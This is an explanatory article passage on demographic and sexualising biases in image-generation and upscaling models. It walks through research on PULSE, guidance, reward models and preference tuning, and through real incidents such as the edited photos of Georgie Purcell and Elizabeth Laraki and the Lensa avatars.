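The codes have to stay on the surface of a sphere, because nearly all the codes from StyleGAN's training lie there and other codes can produce unrealistic faces. The context affects the result only through the comparison in step 2. StyleGAN supplies the prior, since it determines which faces are on the sphere and how much of the sphere each type of face occupies. A white man's face that matches the pixelated photo of Obama when shrunk passes the comparison as well as Obama's own face would.

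Menon and colleagues tested several explanations for the bias. Changing the radius of the sphere or starting from many random points seemed to make no difference. The search found a fitting face for 79% of Black people and 83% of White people, a gap they considered too small to be the main cause. They concluded that the bias came largely from StyleGAN, and quoted an analysis that classed 72.6% of its faces as White and 10.1% as Black. The artist Mario Klingemann suspected that the search caused the bias instead. He used StyleGAN with his own method, starting from different random points, and got more non-white faces from the same picture of Obama.

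### Cats that became dogs

In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment that helps separate the two explanations. They trained a StyleGAN2 generator on pictures of 80% dogs and 20% cats. They then shrank 500 dog pictures and 125 cat pictures, the same mix as in training, and rebuilt them with PULSE and with posterior sampling, which draws a picture at random from P(x | y). They used a classifier to count how many animals came out as the wrong species.

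| Size of input | PULSE: cats wrong (of 125) | PULSE: dogs wrong (of 500) | Posterior sampling: cats wrong | Posterior sampling: dogs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 pixels | 101 | 10 | 70 | 59 |
| 4×4 | 110 | 25 | 94 | 110 |
| 2×2 | 104 | 44 | 97 | 81 |
| 1×1 | 113 | 58 | 102 | 106 |

From 8×8 inputs, PULSE turned about 80% of the cats into dogs and 2% of the dogs into cats. With a generator trained on 80% cats, it got 123 of 125 dogs wrong but only 1 of 500 cats. So the training mix determined which animal PULSE favoured, but the search made the imbalance much worse. In the first test, cats made up 20% of the inputs but only about 5% of PULSE's outputs, compared with 18% for posterior sampling. This suggests that Menon and colleagues and Klingemann were each partly right.

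The bottom row is a good test of the Bayesian account. A single pixel carries almost no information about the species, so posterior sampling should produce dogs 80% of the time whatever the original was. That predicts 100 errors on the cats and 100 on the dogs, close to the observed 102 and 106.

PULSE made fewer errors in total at every size, with 111 against 129 for the 8×8 inputs. But overall accuracy is not a very useful measure here, because a program that ignored the input and always drew a dog would have made 125 errors.

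### Four definitions of fairness

When the input has lost information, the model will reconstruct some members of each group as members of another. Jalal and colleagues define four ways such errors could be fair.

| Definition | What has to be equal | Example with 80 dogs and 20 cats |
|---|---|---|
| Representation demographic parity | The success rate for each group | 90% of dogs stay dogs and 90% of cats stay cats |
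| Proportional representation | Each group's share of the originals and of the outputs | 80 dogs and 20 cats come out |
| Conditional proportional representation | The same shares, for each particular input | If 30% of the pictures that shrink to a certain blur are cats, so are 30% of its reconstructions |
| Symmetric pairwise error | The number of errors in each direction | If 10 dogs become cats, 10 cats become dogs |

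Posterior sampling meets every definition except representation demographic parity. For any blur, its outputs have the same mix as the originals that could have produced it, which is conditional proportional representation. Averaging over all blurs gives proportional representation. Symmetric pairwise error also holds because, for a given blur, the original and the reconstruction are like two independent draws from the same distribution, so drawing a cat and then a dog is as probable as the reverse.

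Because the argument doesn't depend on how the groups are defined, it holds for species, age, glasses or any other grouping, including those that nobody has labelled. In a test on 500 faces, 10 children without glasses came out as adults and 10 adults without glasses came out as children, all still without glasses. Jalal and colleagues prove that no other method achieves conditional proportional representation for every possible grouping. In practice, the guarantee depends on how accurate the model's prior and its sampling approximation are.

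Equal numbers of errors mean unequal error rates when the groups differ in size. With a completely uninformative input, posterior sampling turns 16 of the 20 cats into dogs and 16 of the 80 dogs into cats. A cat has an 80% chance of coming out wrong and a dog only 20%.

Equalising the success rates would make the output disproportionate. Suppose a method gets 90% of each species right. Of the 80 dogs, 72 stay dogs, and 2 of the 20 cats become dogs, so the output has 74 dogs and 26 cats. In general, if the majority's share is p and the success rate is a, the majority's share of the output is ap + (1 − a)(1 − p). This equals p only if a = 1 or p = ½. So when one group makes up more than half of the population and the evidence is imperfect, no method can satisfy both definitions. The same holds with more than two groups, because the majority loses more members through errors than it can gain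 from all the smaller groups combined.

Whether success rates are equal also depends on how people define the groups. Suppose a method gets the group right for 80% of White faces, 80% of South Asian faces and 80% of East Asian faces, and some of the South Asian faces it gets wrong come out as East Asian. Merging the two Asian groups turns those errors into successes. The Asian rate rises above 80% while the White rate stays the same, so the method is no longer fair by this measure.

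A developer who prefers equal success rates can reweight the prior. For two groups, counting each as half of the population is enough. Reweighting requires group labels, and the output will overrepresent the minority. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred definition treats individuals equally, which conflicts with the view that historically oppressed groups deserve particular attention. None of the four definitions considers image quality, so a method could satisfy any one of them while drawing every minority face badly.

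### Faces from skewed and balanced training sets

The cats and dogs in the main test came in the same proportions as in training, but the people who use a tool may not resemble its training data. Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, studied this mismatch with faces. They started from FairFace, a collection with roughly equal numbers from seven racial categories, and selected a subset, UnfairFace, in which over 80% of the faces are labelled White, a mix similar to that of common face collections. They trained five methods on each collection and had them enlarge 1,400 small faces, 200 from each category, from 16×16 to 128×128 pixels. They then used a classifier to check whether each face had changed category.

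| Method | Faces that changed category after UnfairFace training | After FairFace training |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| pSp (maps the input directly to a latent code) | 56% | 37% |
| fair-pSp (pSp with training changes for fairness) | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM (diffusion restoration) | 68% | 36% |

DDRM was the most sensitive to the training data. It also aims to sample from the posterior, but uses a faster procedure of about 20 steps. Since posterior sampling had an error rate of 33% with the same skewed training data, the small pictures must have contained useful evidence that DDRM did not use. The models also differ in other ways, so the faster procedure may not be the only reason. Posterior sampling tended to produce blurrier faces.

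Balanced training reduced every method's errors, but some of the improvement may come from FairFace being about four times as large as UnfairFace. Even after balanced training, no method passed the researchers' statistical tests for equal success rates or proportional output. With 1,400 faces, however, a test can detect fairly small differences, and DDRM's differences were far smaller after balanced training. The classifier is another weakness because it is only about 71% accurate on FairFace. The researchers therefore used only originals that it labelled correctly, but it could still mislabel the enlarged faces.

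To see what the models produced with almost no evidence, Laszkiewicz and colleagues averaged all the test faces in each category and shrank each average to 4×4 pixels. They then ran the three methods that can give varied results 100 times each on every shrunken image. The scores for the models trained on UnfairFace imply that about 97% of PULSE's faces, 94% of DDRM's and 71% of posterior sampling's came out as White. After balanced training, DDRM and posterior sampling came close to an even spread, though they still produced too few Black faces. PULSE with balanced training produced no White faces, and almost all of its outputs were labelled Southeast Asian or Latino Hispanic.

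Extremely skewed training data can override even good evidence. Shen, Plested and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Biases and Prejudice of Facial Synthesis via Semantic Latent Space*, trained models to turn a side view of a face into a front view. When the training set contained only men, just 8.9% of women's side views produced a woman's face. Under Bayes' rule, a group that is missing from the training data is especially difficult because a prior of zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero.

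Shen and colleagues also gave their models plain grey squares instead of faces. The models whose training sets were at least 90% male turned every square into a man. Those trained on equal numbers of men and women produced women from 21 of 27 squares, so a balanced training set did not lead to a balanced default. Across all the models, lighter squares produced mostly men, while darker ones gave a more even split. The training photographs of men were brighter on average, so even a blank square may have contained some evidence of gender.

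## Why a model's defaults differ from its training data

The third premise of the complaint, that learned likelihood follows the training data, is only partly true. Shen and colleagues' balanced training set, for example, did not lead to a balanced default. Developers also filter the data they collect, sharpen the model's outputs, tune or select those outputs with scoring models, and build a product around the result. Any of these steps can shift a default. Researchers call it amplification when a default is more lopsided than the training data.

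### Collection and filtering

Web images associated with a phrase can be very different from what the phrase means. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) examined LAION-2B-en, a collection of 2.32 billion web images with English text that was used to train Stable Diffusion. For each of 50 countries, the researchers used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to find the 100 images closest to the country's name plus "body", as in "japanese body". For Japan, over 90% of the images were explicit, against an average of 22% across the 50 countries. Indonesia, Thailand and India were also among the five countries with the highest shares.

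The phrase doesn't mention nudity. A comparison of average body sizes would fit it just as well, and that is one of the things Stable Diffusion drew for "u.s. american body". Schramowski and colleagues link the difference to the sexual stereotyping of Asian women in Western countries, which the English-language web reflects.

They then had Stable Diffusion generate 100 pictures for each country from the same phrases.

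| Explicit images | Japan | Average of 50 countries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 closest images in the training collection | Over 90% | 22% |
| 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion | Over 75% | 35% |

Japan ranked first in both the collection and the model's outputs, so the association carried over from the data to the model. But Japan's share was lower in the outputs than in the collection, while the average was higher. The search may explain part of this mismatch, because a hundred images are a tiny fraction of those the model learned from about bodies or about Japan, and CLIP's own associations may have pushed explicit images towards the top of the results.

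Broad counts of who appears in a collection also predict a model's defaults poorly. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million people in an earlier LAION collection. About 42% were men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. The researchers say this imbalance explains why CLIP models treat men as the default gender. But if a model generated men and women in those proportions, about 45% would still be women, so a strong male default must have some other source.

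Associations with particular words are a better candidate explanation. Among images with crime-related words in their captions, the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole collection, and the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high. The race labels are less certain than the gender labels, because the classifier agreed only moderately well with human annotators on race, though the annotators agreed with each other hardly any better.

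Filtering changes the collection before the model is trained on it. LAION's creators labelled suspected inappropriate images in their larger collection but left them in, and Stable Diffusion's developers did not remove them either. (A later version left out sexual content, and a later section covers the effects.) After training on all of LAION-2B-en, the developers trained the model further on subsets, including LAION-Aesthetics. The LAION aesthetic predictor scores how attractive a picture looks without considering its caption. If such a predictor gives higher scores to pictures of some kinds of people or clothing, selecting pictures by score will make those kinds more common in the training data, even if nobody intended it.

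### Sharpening with guidance

Text-to-image models often produce incoherent pictures that don't match the prompt if they simply sample from what they have learned. As Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, explain, almost all modern ones therefore use **classifier-free guidance**, which strengthens the influence of the prompt. During training, the program sometimes leaves out the prompt, so the model learns to predict noise both with and without one. At each step of generation, the program combines the two predictions:

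guided noise = ε(x, ∅) + γ × [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the noisy picture, ε(x, c) is the noise the model predicts with the prompt c, and ε(x, ∅) is the noise it predicts with no prompt. The guidance scale γ sets how strongly the prompt affects the result. When γ is 1, the result is ε(x, c). Higher values exaggerate the prompt's effect, and Schramowski and colleagues give 20 as the usual upper limit.

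*Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the distribution that this formula implies at each noise level:

guided p(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) × [p(x | c) / p(x)]^(γ − 1)

Stronger guidance typically reduces diversity. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of generating a minority person and an 80% chance of generating a majority person for a given prompt, but generates the two equally often without a prompt. A guidance scale of 2 squares the probabilities to 0.04 and 0.64, which become about 6% and 94% when rescaled to add up to 1. At a scale of 5, the minority's share falls to 0.1%.

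The result is different if the two types are not equally common without the prompt.

| Minority share without the prompt | Share with the prompt | Share after guidance at a scale of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 36% |

In the last row, the prompt makes the minority more likely than usual, and guidance exaggerates this until the minority is overrepresented. Guidance therefore amplifies whatever the prompt makes more likely, which may not be the most common content. With a blank prompt, the two predictions are identical, so this kind of guidance has no effect. When a user expands a photograph without typing anything, text guidance can sharpen the default only if the product adds its own text.

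These figures treat each type of person as a single picture and assume that the formula describes the finished images. Bradley and Nakkiran prove that in general it does not. The program applies guidance separately at every noise level, and the combined steps do not sample from the formula's distribution. In a simple case they solve exactly, the outputs have a variance of 1 without guidance. At a guidance scale of 5, the formula predicts a variance of 0.33. DDPM, a standard sampling method that adds fresh noise at each step, gives 0.22, and DDIM, which adds none, gives 0.06. So two tools with the same model, prompt and guidance scale can differ greatly in the variety of their outputs if they use different sampling methods.

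In another of their examples, the data form two widely separated clusters and the prompt selects one. The formula predicts almost no change, yet guidance moved the centre of the outputs away from the centre of the cluster. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for models that fill in masked symbols instead of removing noise. In its example, the outputs differed from the formula's prediction at every guidance strength above zero. Squaring 20% and 80% illustrates how sharpening works, but measuring how much a real tool sharpens requires generating pictures at several guidance settings and counting the results.

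### What reward models prefer

A reward model, often trained on human preferences, scores a generator's outputs. Developers use these scores to filter training data, fine-tune generators and choose among several pictures. If the reward model gives higher scores to pictures of certain people or bodies, the generator's default can move towards them even though its original training data stay the same.

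Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested this with a method called ReNO, which leaves the generator's weights alone and searches for better starting noise. ReNO repeats the following update 100 times:

new noise = old noise + η × gradient of [K(noise) + λ × R(picture, prompt)]

R is the reward model's score, λ is the weight of that reward, K is a term that regularises the noise, and η is the step size. The gradient is the direction in which the bracketed total rises fastest. ReNO's search resembles PULSE's, but it looks for a picture that scores well rather than a face that matches a small picture.

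The generators were SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α, which all make a picture in one step. Three of the reward models were trained on human preferences. PickScore was trained on the choices of web app users, and ImageReward and HPS on annotators' rankings. The researchers also used CLIP and an aesthetic score.

As a control, the researchers included a score called Incompression, a fixed formula based on the amount of fine detail in a picture. Because the formula isn't learned from data, it gives an idea of what optimisation does without a learned preference. The paper's main text describes it as increasing fine detail, but the appendix describes it as reducing fine detail. The researchers also warn that even this score may favour some visual features over others.

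#### Sexual content

For this test, the researchers used prompts for full-body photographs of men and women in everyday situations, such as eating a pizza or holding a book. Some prompts also specified a race. A classifier sorted each picture into neutral, low, medium or high sexual content, and the researchers counted all but the neutral pictures.

Optimising for PickScore raised the rate of sexual content by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The largest rise was 25 points, for PickScore with PixArt-α. Bare skin as a share of the body also grew 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some of the example pictures, the subject went from clothed to undressed although the prompt stayed the same.

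The averages are raw changes, not adjusted for any effect of the control score. They also combine mild and explicit content, so they are not rates of nudity. But these limitations apply to both men and women, and neither readily explains why the increase was 2.7 times as large for women.

#### Race and gender

In the second test, each prompt named one of 15 occupations but no race or gender. The researchers searched for starting noise that made the generator draw, for instance, an Asian woman when asked only for a doctor. They then optimised the noise for each reward model and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed.

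| Reward model | Non-White subjects classified as White after optimisation |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

With both HPS and ImageReward, over 80% of the images of Black subjects were classified as White, while White subjects almost always stayed White. More than 39% of female subjects became male under ImageReward and 26% under CLIP.

The generators may have caused some of this. The researchers had to search for unusual noise to get many of the non-White subjects, so almost any disturbance might have returned the picture to the generator's usual output. However, when they optimised for low scores instead, non-White subjects kept their race more often, and HPS and ImageReward turned more of the other subjects Black. A simple return to the generator's default would not depend on the direction of the search in this way.

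The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. CLIP assigned the race labels by comparing each picture with photographs of people who had reported their own race. PickScore and HPS are also based on CLIP, so a change that raises their scores could affect the label even if a person would see no change of race. The weight λ also differed between reward models, so the ranking in the table may partly reflect how strongly each one was applied.

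Abdel Magid and colleagues found the same preferences when they scored existing pictures, without any optimisation. They used sets of pictures that differed mainly in the subject's race and gender, and added VQAScore, which measures how well a picture matches its text. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked them highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones. For occupations, scores tended to be higher for men in jobs that mostly men do and for women in jobs that mostly women do, according to US employment figures. The only exceptions were among jobs that mostly women do, many of which still had higher scores for men.

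The demographic effects were weaker in pictures with more context, such as a uniform or workplace. This fits the Bayesian account.

#### What this means for products

Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that any system using these reward models applies a demographically skewed filter. Their scoring tests support this, but they did not test a deployed product, fine-tune a generator or measure what happens when a program picks the best of several pictures. A hundred rounds of optimisation may change a picture much more than picking the best of several would. One-step generators, which learn by imitating slower ones, can also have biases of their own.

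The prompts also asked for whole new pictures. When a tool extends a real photograph, the visible face and clothing limit how much a reward model can change the result. The region below the crop has no such limits, so a reward model that favours bare skin could affect what the tool generates there, but the experiments did not include this case.

Even a simple selection step can in principle have a large effect. Suppose 20% of a generator's pictures show a minority person, and the program makes four pictures and shows the user the one with the highest score. If pictures of majority people always score higher, the user sees a minority person only when all four pictures show one, which happens 0.16% of the time. Real scoring doesn't always favour the majority, so the real effect would be smaller.

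### Human raters prefer typical text

Language models go through a similar stage, in which developers tune them towards answers that human raters prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar wording and that tuning turns this preference into less varied output. They describe a rater's score as:

score = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model) + noise

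The base model is the language model before tuning, and its probabilities are used to measure how typical a piece of text is. If α is above zero, raters score typical text higher than its quality deserves.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Going from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

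This is good evidence that raters prefer typical answers, but less clear evidence of a bias. Typical answers may be better in ways other than correctness, such as being clearer or better organised, which would give raters good reason to prefer them.

The mathematics of tuning shows how a modest preference can have a large effect. Tuning raises the expected score but penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with β as the strength of the penalty. The best solution is:

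tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, the quality term cancels, and their relative probabilities depend only on their base probabilities raised to the power γ. With α and β both at 0.57, γ is 2, so two such answers with base probabilities of 20% and 80% end up at 6% and 94%. Unlike guidance, this sharpening always favours what was already common, and it gets stronger as the penalty gets weaker.

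A user who asks a tuned model five times for a joke about coffee can get the same joke each time. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing by asking the tuned model for several answers with their probabilities. Much of the variety was evidently still in the tuned model, so a lack of variety in the original training text cannot be the main reason for the repetition.

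Other research points to the preference stage too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved diversity, while tuning on preferences reduced it. After preference tuning, 40–79% of the questions in a truthfulness test each produced answers that all had essentially the same meaning. This may be harmless or even an improvement for factual questions, but it would be a serious loss in fiction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can leave a model less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

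### What the product adds

The same model can have different defaults in different products. Stable Diffusion comes with a classifier that withholds pictures it flags as unsafe. Schramowski and colleagues gave the image site Lexica prompts whose results this classifier would have blocked, and the site produced the pictures, apparently without restriction. Some providers also rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it.

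A product can also steer the model during generation. Schramowski and colleagues' method, Safe Latent Diffusion, adds a third noise prediction to the usual two, based on a list of unwanted concepts such as nudity and violence, and uses it to move the picture away from those concepts. With a strong setting, the share of explicit pictures for "japanese body" fell from over 75% to 12%, and the average across countries fell from 35% to about 9%. The training data and the model's weights did not change.

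Steering did not remove the underlying association. Countries with more explicit pictures before steering still tended to have more afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.52 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship).

### How much of a default comes from the data

Girrbach and colleagues measured how well the data predict a model's gender defaults. For each word in a long list of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they took the LAION-400M images that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men, and calculated the proportion of women. They then used two early versions of Stable Diffusion to generate up to 100 usable pictures per word and calculated the same proportion. A straight-line fit from the data explained 63–64% of the variation between words in the models' pictures. For CLIP models, the figure was mostly 60–70%.

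The 60–70% figure measures how well the data predict differences between words, not how much of the bias the data cause, and it can't detect amplification that follows a regular pattern. Suppose women make up 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% of the training images for four words, and 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of the model's pictures for the same words. The data then explain 100% of the variation, even though the model has doubled every imbalance.

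Some of the unexplained part also comes from the data. A word can become associated with a gender indirectly, by appearing alongside other words associated with that gender, and a count of direct pairings misses this. The Stable Diffusion models were also trained on subsets of a larger LAION collection, so LAION-400M only approximates their training data. Because the study is correlational, it cannot rule out that other parts of the system, such as a text encoder trained on different web data, supplied some of the same associations. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with non-White people.

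The training images explain much of why these models tend to depict men for some words and women for others. They do not determine how large the imbalance is, because guidance, selection and safety steering can all change it without any change to the data. A provider can adjust these from one day to the next.

Reward models are harder to classify, because their preferences also come from data, namely a separate collection of human choices and whatever the reward model learned from the web before seeing them. A developer who rebalanced the generator's training images would not change these preferences. Data that developers add late in training can also create a default directly. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about a lighthouse and someone called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

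They could do this because the data were open. With a closed product, an outsider who sees only finished pictures can show that a default exists but usually cannot tell which of these stages produced it.

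## Sexualised completions of photographs of women

A sexualised completion adds bare skin or sexual emphasis that neither the context nor the request called for. A larger bust, a straining button or a pose may add this emphasis even if the person is fully dressed. The best-known cases involve photographs of women.

Whether a completion is sexualised depends on what the context supports. If a photograph shows a woman on a beach in a bikini top, bikini bottoms are a sensible inference. Adding the same bottoms under a blazer would be a sexualised completion. A completion can be inaccurate without being sexualised, as when a model gives a speaker a plain navy jacket instead of the cardigan she wore.

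The definition also excludes the requested undressing discussed earlier, but some requests are harder to classify. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI offered a "spicy" setting in Grok Imagine, which makes pictures and turns them into short videos. A reporter for The Verge generated a picture of Taylor Swift at a music festival, chose the setting without asking for nudity, and got a video of her topless. Anyone who selects "spicy" has asked for something suggestive, so the result is not purely a default, but the system decided how explicit to make it. Gizmodo tried the setting on various public figures and got not-safe-for-work videos only of women. The request was the same for men and women, so it does not explain this difference.

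### Ten cropped faces

Steed and Caliskan (2021), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, tested what a model adds below a cropped face. They used iGPT, an OpenAI model that completes pictures one pixel at a time. To avoid harming real people, they chose ten artificial portraits, five of women and five of men. They cropped each portrait below the neck and had iGPT complete it eight times, which gave 40 completions for each gender. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

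| What the model added | Women's faces | Men's faces |
|---|---|---|
| Bikini or low-cut top (for men, no shirt or a low-cut top) | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Suit or other career clothing | No figure given | 17 of 40 (42.5%) |

Steed and Caliskan fairly call this a "qualitative case study". Forty completions of five faces are weaker evidence than completions of forty faces, and as few as three of the women's faces could have produced all 21 revealing results. "Low-cut top" also includes ordinary summer clothes, and necklines are hard to judge in pictures 32 pixels wide. Still, a sevenfold difference is large, and most of these problems apply to the men's pictures too.

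The experiment is useful partly because iGPT is so simple. It learned from images without captions or labels, and it had no text prompt, guidance or reward model. The researchers sampled from its learned probabilities without sharpening them. The difference between women and men must therefore have come from the training images and how the model learned from them. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI saw a cropped photo of AOC* (2021), Deborah Raji, who studies bias in facial recognition, says earlier criticism focused on how people label images, whereas this study points to which images a dataset contains.

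Steed and Caliskan suggest that the completions reflect the sexualised portrayal of women on the internet. That is plausible, but the training set, ImageNet, is a collection of 1.2 million pictures that researchers organised by object, not a random sample of the internet. Its categories include "bikini", "suit" and "Windsor tie", and choosing them probably made bikinis and ties much more common in the collection than in everyday photographs.

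Most of the paper is about a different test, which measures how closely a model's internal representations associate groups of people with particular ideas. The representations iGPT uses to predict the next pixel showed very little significant bias on this test. A developer who relied on this test alone could have missed the bias in the completions.

### Georgie Purcell's dress

In late January 2024, the Australian broadcaster Nine used a picture of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian Parliament, in a story about duck hunting. She had worn a dress in the original photograph. The New Daily's *Adobe casts doubt on Nine’s photo-editing excuse* reported that the broadcast version showed her with a larger bust and in a top that exposed her midriff. Purcell posted the two pictures side by side and wrote that she couldn't imagine this happening to a male MP.

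Nine apologised. Its Melbourne news director, Hugh Nailon, said the graphics department had resized a photograph found online, and that "automation by Photoshop" had produced an image inconsistent with the original. A post on Adobe's user forum, *News station blames Photoshop for sexist edit of female politician in Australia* (2024), quotes an ABC report in which Nine identified the tool as Generative Expand. Adobe responded that any changes "would have required human intervention and approval".

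Both accounts can be true, although several news outlets treated Adobe's statement as a rebuttal. Someone had to open the photograph, extend the canvas, accept one of the results and put it on air, but they could have done so without asking for a bare midriff or even noticing it. A graphics worker at a major Australian network told Crikey (2024) that colleagues used Photoshop's AI features many times a day and that few people checked their work.

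Nine's explanation can account for Purcell's enlarged bust only if the crop ended above it or cut across it, because Generative Expand fills in the area beyond the old edges. Otherwise, someone must have changed that part of the picture in another way. Nine also had an obvious reason to blame software. The case shows how a sexualised completion can reach a television audience, but it is weak evidence of how often Photoshop produces one.

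### Crikey's test on six politicians

A Crikey reporter then tried to reproduce the result and see whether the same thing would happen to male politicians. The reporter installed a fresh copy of Photoshop under a new Adobe account and collected photographs of Purcell and five party leaders. The photographs had similar angles, ended just below the chest, and included both formal and casual clothes. The reporter extended each one downwards, left the prompt blank and looked only at the first three options.

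| Politician | Photograph | What Photoshop added |
|---|---|---|
| Georgie Purcell | Apparently the crop Nine used | Bikini briefs or tiny shorts |
| Pauline Hanson | In Parliament | A short dress and bare legs |
| Pauline Hanson | Facebook profile picture | A bare midriff and sports tights |
| Jacinta Allan | Professional headshot | Briefs |
| Jacinta Allan | Newspaper photograph in a blouse | Trousers |
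| Anthony Albanese, Peter Dutton and Adam Bandt | In suits | Suits every time |
| Male leaders | In T-shirts | Jeans or other full-length trousers every time |

The reporter called the experiment "far from scientific" because it involved few people and few attempts, and the photographs still varied. Men's and women's formal clothes also differ, which matters for the pictures of men in suits because a suit jacket makes matching trousers very likely, while a blouse could go with trousers, a skirt or a dress. But this difference does not explain the briefs, which do not go with anyone's professional headshot. The T-shirts are a better comparison because they reveal much less about what is below them, and the men in T-shirts still got full-length trousers.

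The article describes one outcome for each photograph but not how many of the three options matched it, so the rate of revealing options is difficult to estimate. If a third of Photoshop's options for women were revealing, about 70% of photographs would have at least one among their first three options.

The crop also affects these results. Thomson told RMIT that a tight crop of Purcell's photograph could plausibly lead to a version with a bare midriff. Crikey's photographs were cropped high enough that Photoshop had to fill in a lot, but the crops were similar for men and women. The crop therefore doesn't explain why Photoshop generated briefs for some of the women and trousers for all of the men.

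A return to the prior may not fully explain these completions either. The model may also have made poor use of the visible part of the image, as with the blond hair in the half-covered portrait described earlier. A professional headshot or a parliamentary chamber is evidence of formal clothing, so a model that used this evidence well would rarely add briefs.

The contents of the training data are also unclear. Adobe says it trained Firefly, the model behind the feature, on licensed material such as its own stock photographs and on public-domain content. If so, excluding unlicensed web images is not enough to prevent this kind of default, perhaps because stock libraries contain many fashion, fitness and swimwear pictures of women. Adobe has updated its models since early 2024, so the results may not apply to Photoshop today.

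### Elizabeth Laraki's blouse

Elizabeth Laraki, a designer who had worked at Google and Facebook, was due to speak at a conference on AI and user experience when she saw her photograph in an advertisement for it. On October 15, 2024, she posted the advertisement beside her original portrait. In the advertisement, her blouse was open further and what looked like a bra showed underneath. Its pockets had also disappeared, according to NDTV's *Unbuttoned Blouse, Made-Up Bra* (2024).

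In the incident mentioned earlier, the conference staff expanded a square crop of a tall portrait. The host told Laraki that the woman running the conference's social media had used an AI expansion tool. The AI Incident Database quotes Laraki as saying that "AI invented the bottom part of the image". The organisers apologised and removed the picture.

Laraki's case fits the definition more clearly than Purcell's. The original portrait shows what the model got wrong, and nothing in the explanation for the edit suggests that anyone wanted a more revealing picture. The missing pockets, which have nothing to do with sex, suggest that the tool generated a plausible shirt without access to the real one, and that the open buttons arose the same way. A single picture cannot show whether this result was typical of the tool, which Laraki did not name.

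The change was also small enough for staff to miss. Laraki herself first wondered whether her bra had been showing in her profile picture all along. Public cases are probably a poor measure of how common such edits are, because they depend on the person in the picture seeing the result, remembering the original and being willing to draw attention to it.

### Lensa's avatars

Lensa is a photo-editing app that became very popular in late 2022 for its "Magic Avatars". *Avatars Gone Wild* explains that users uploaded 10 to 20 photographs and chose a gender, and the app then used Stable Diffusion to make portraits of them in styles such as fantasy and comic book. The photographs showed the model what the user looked like, but the model had to invent the clothes, poses and settings.

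A reporter for MIT Technology Review (2022) hoped for flattering portraits like those her colleagues received, which included astronauts and warriors. Of her 100 avatars, 16 were topless and another 14 had skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. She has Asian heritage, and wrote that this seemed to be the only thing the model had picked up from her selfies. The Hustle's *Why is this AI app undressing female users without their consent?* also describes hypersexualised pictures of women, as well as lightened skin.

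An avatar is less constrained than an expanded photograph. A user who chooses a fantasy style invites costumes that would be out of place on a conference poster, and fantasy art often sexualises women. This may explain some of the skimpy clothes, although a fantasy portrait need not be topless, and the app's terms of service banned nudes.

The reporter's suspicion about her heritage is consistent with Schramowski and colleagues' finding that Stable Diffusion generated explicit images for the prompt "japanese body" far more often than it did, on average, for the same prompt with other countries. But all 100 avatars came from one person's photographs. A proper test would have women of different backgrounds upload similar selfies and choose the same styles.

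### Evidence from text-to-image models

Studies of text-to-image models use far more pictures, but they test a different task. The model receives a phrase such as "a woman from Peru" and generates the face, body and framing, whereas a model completing a photograph already has most of these. The studies can show which associations a model has learned, but not how strongly a collar or jacket visible in a photograph would counteract them.

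For *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts of the form "a front-facing photo of a woman from Peru". An automatic detector scored each picture on several categories, including "sexy" and "neutral". The average "sexy" score was 0.26 for women and 0.04 for men, but it varied greatly by country.

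| Country in the prompt | Average "sexy" score for women | Average "neutral" score for women |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Australia | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| United Kingdom | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

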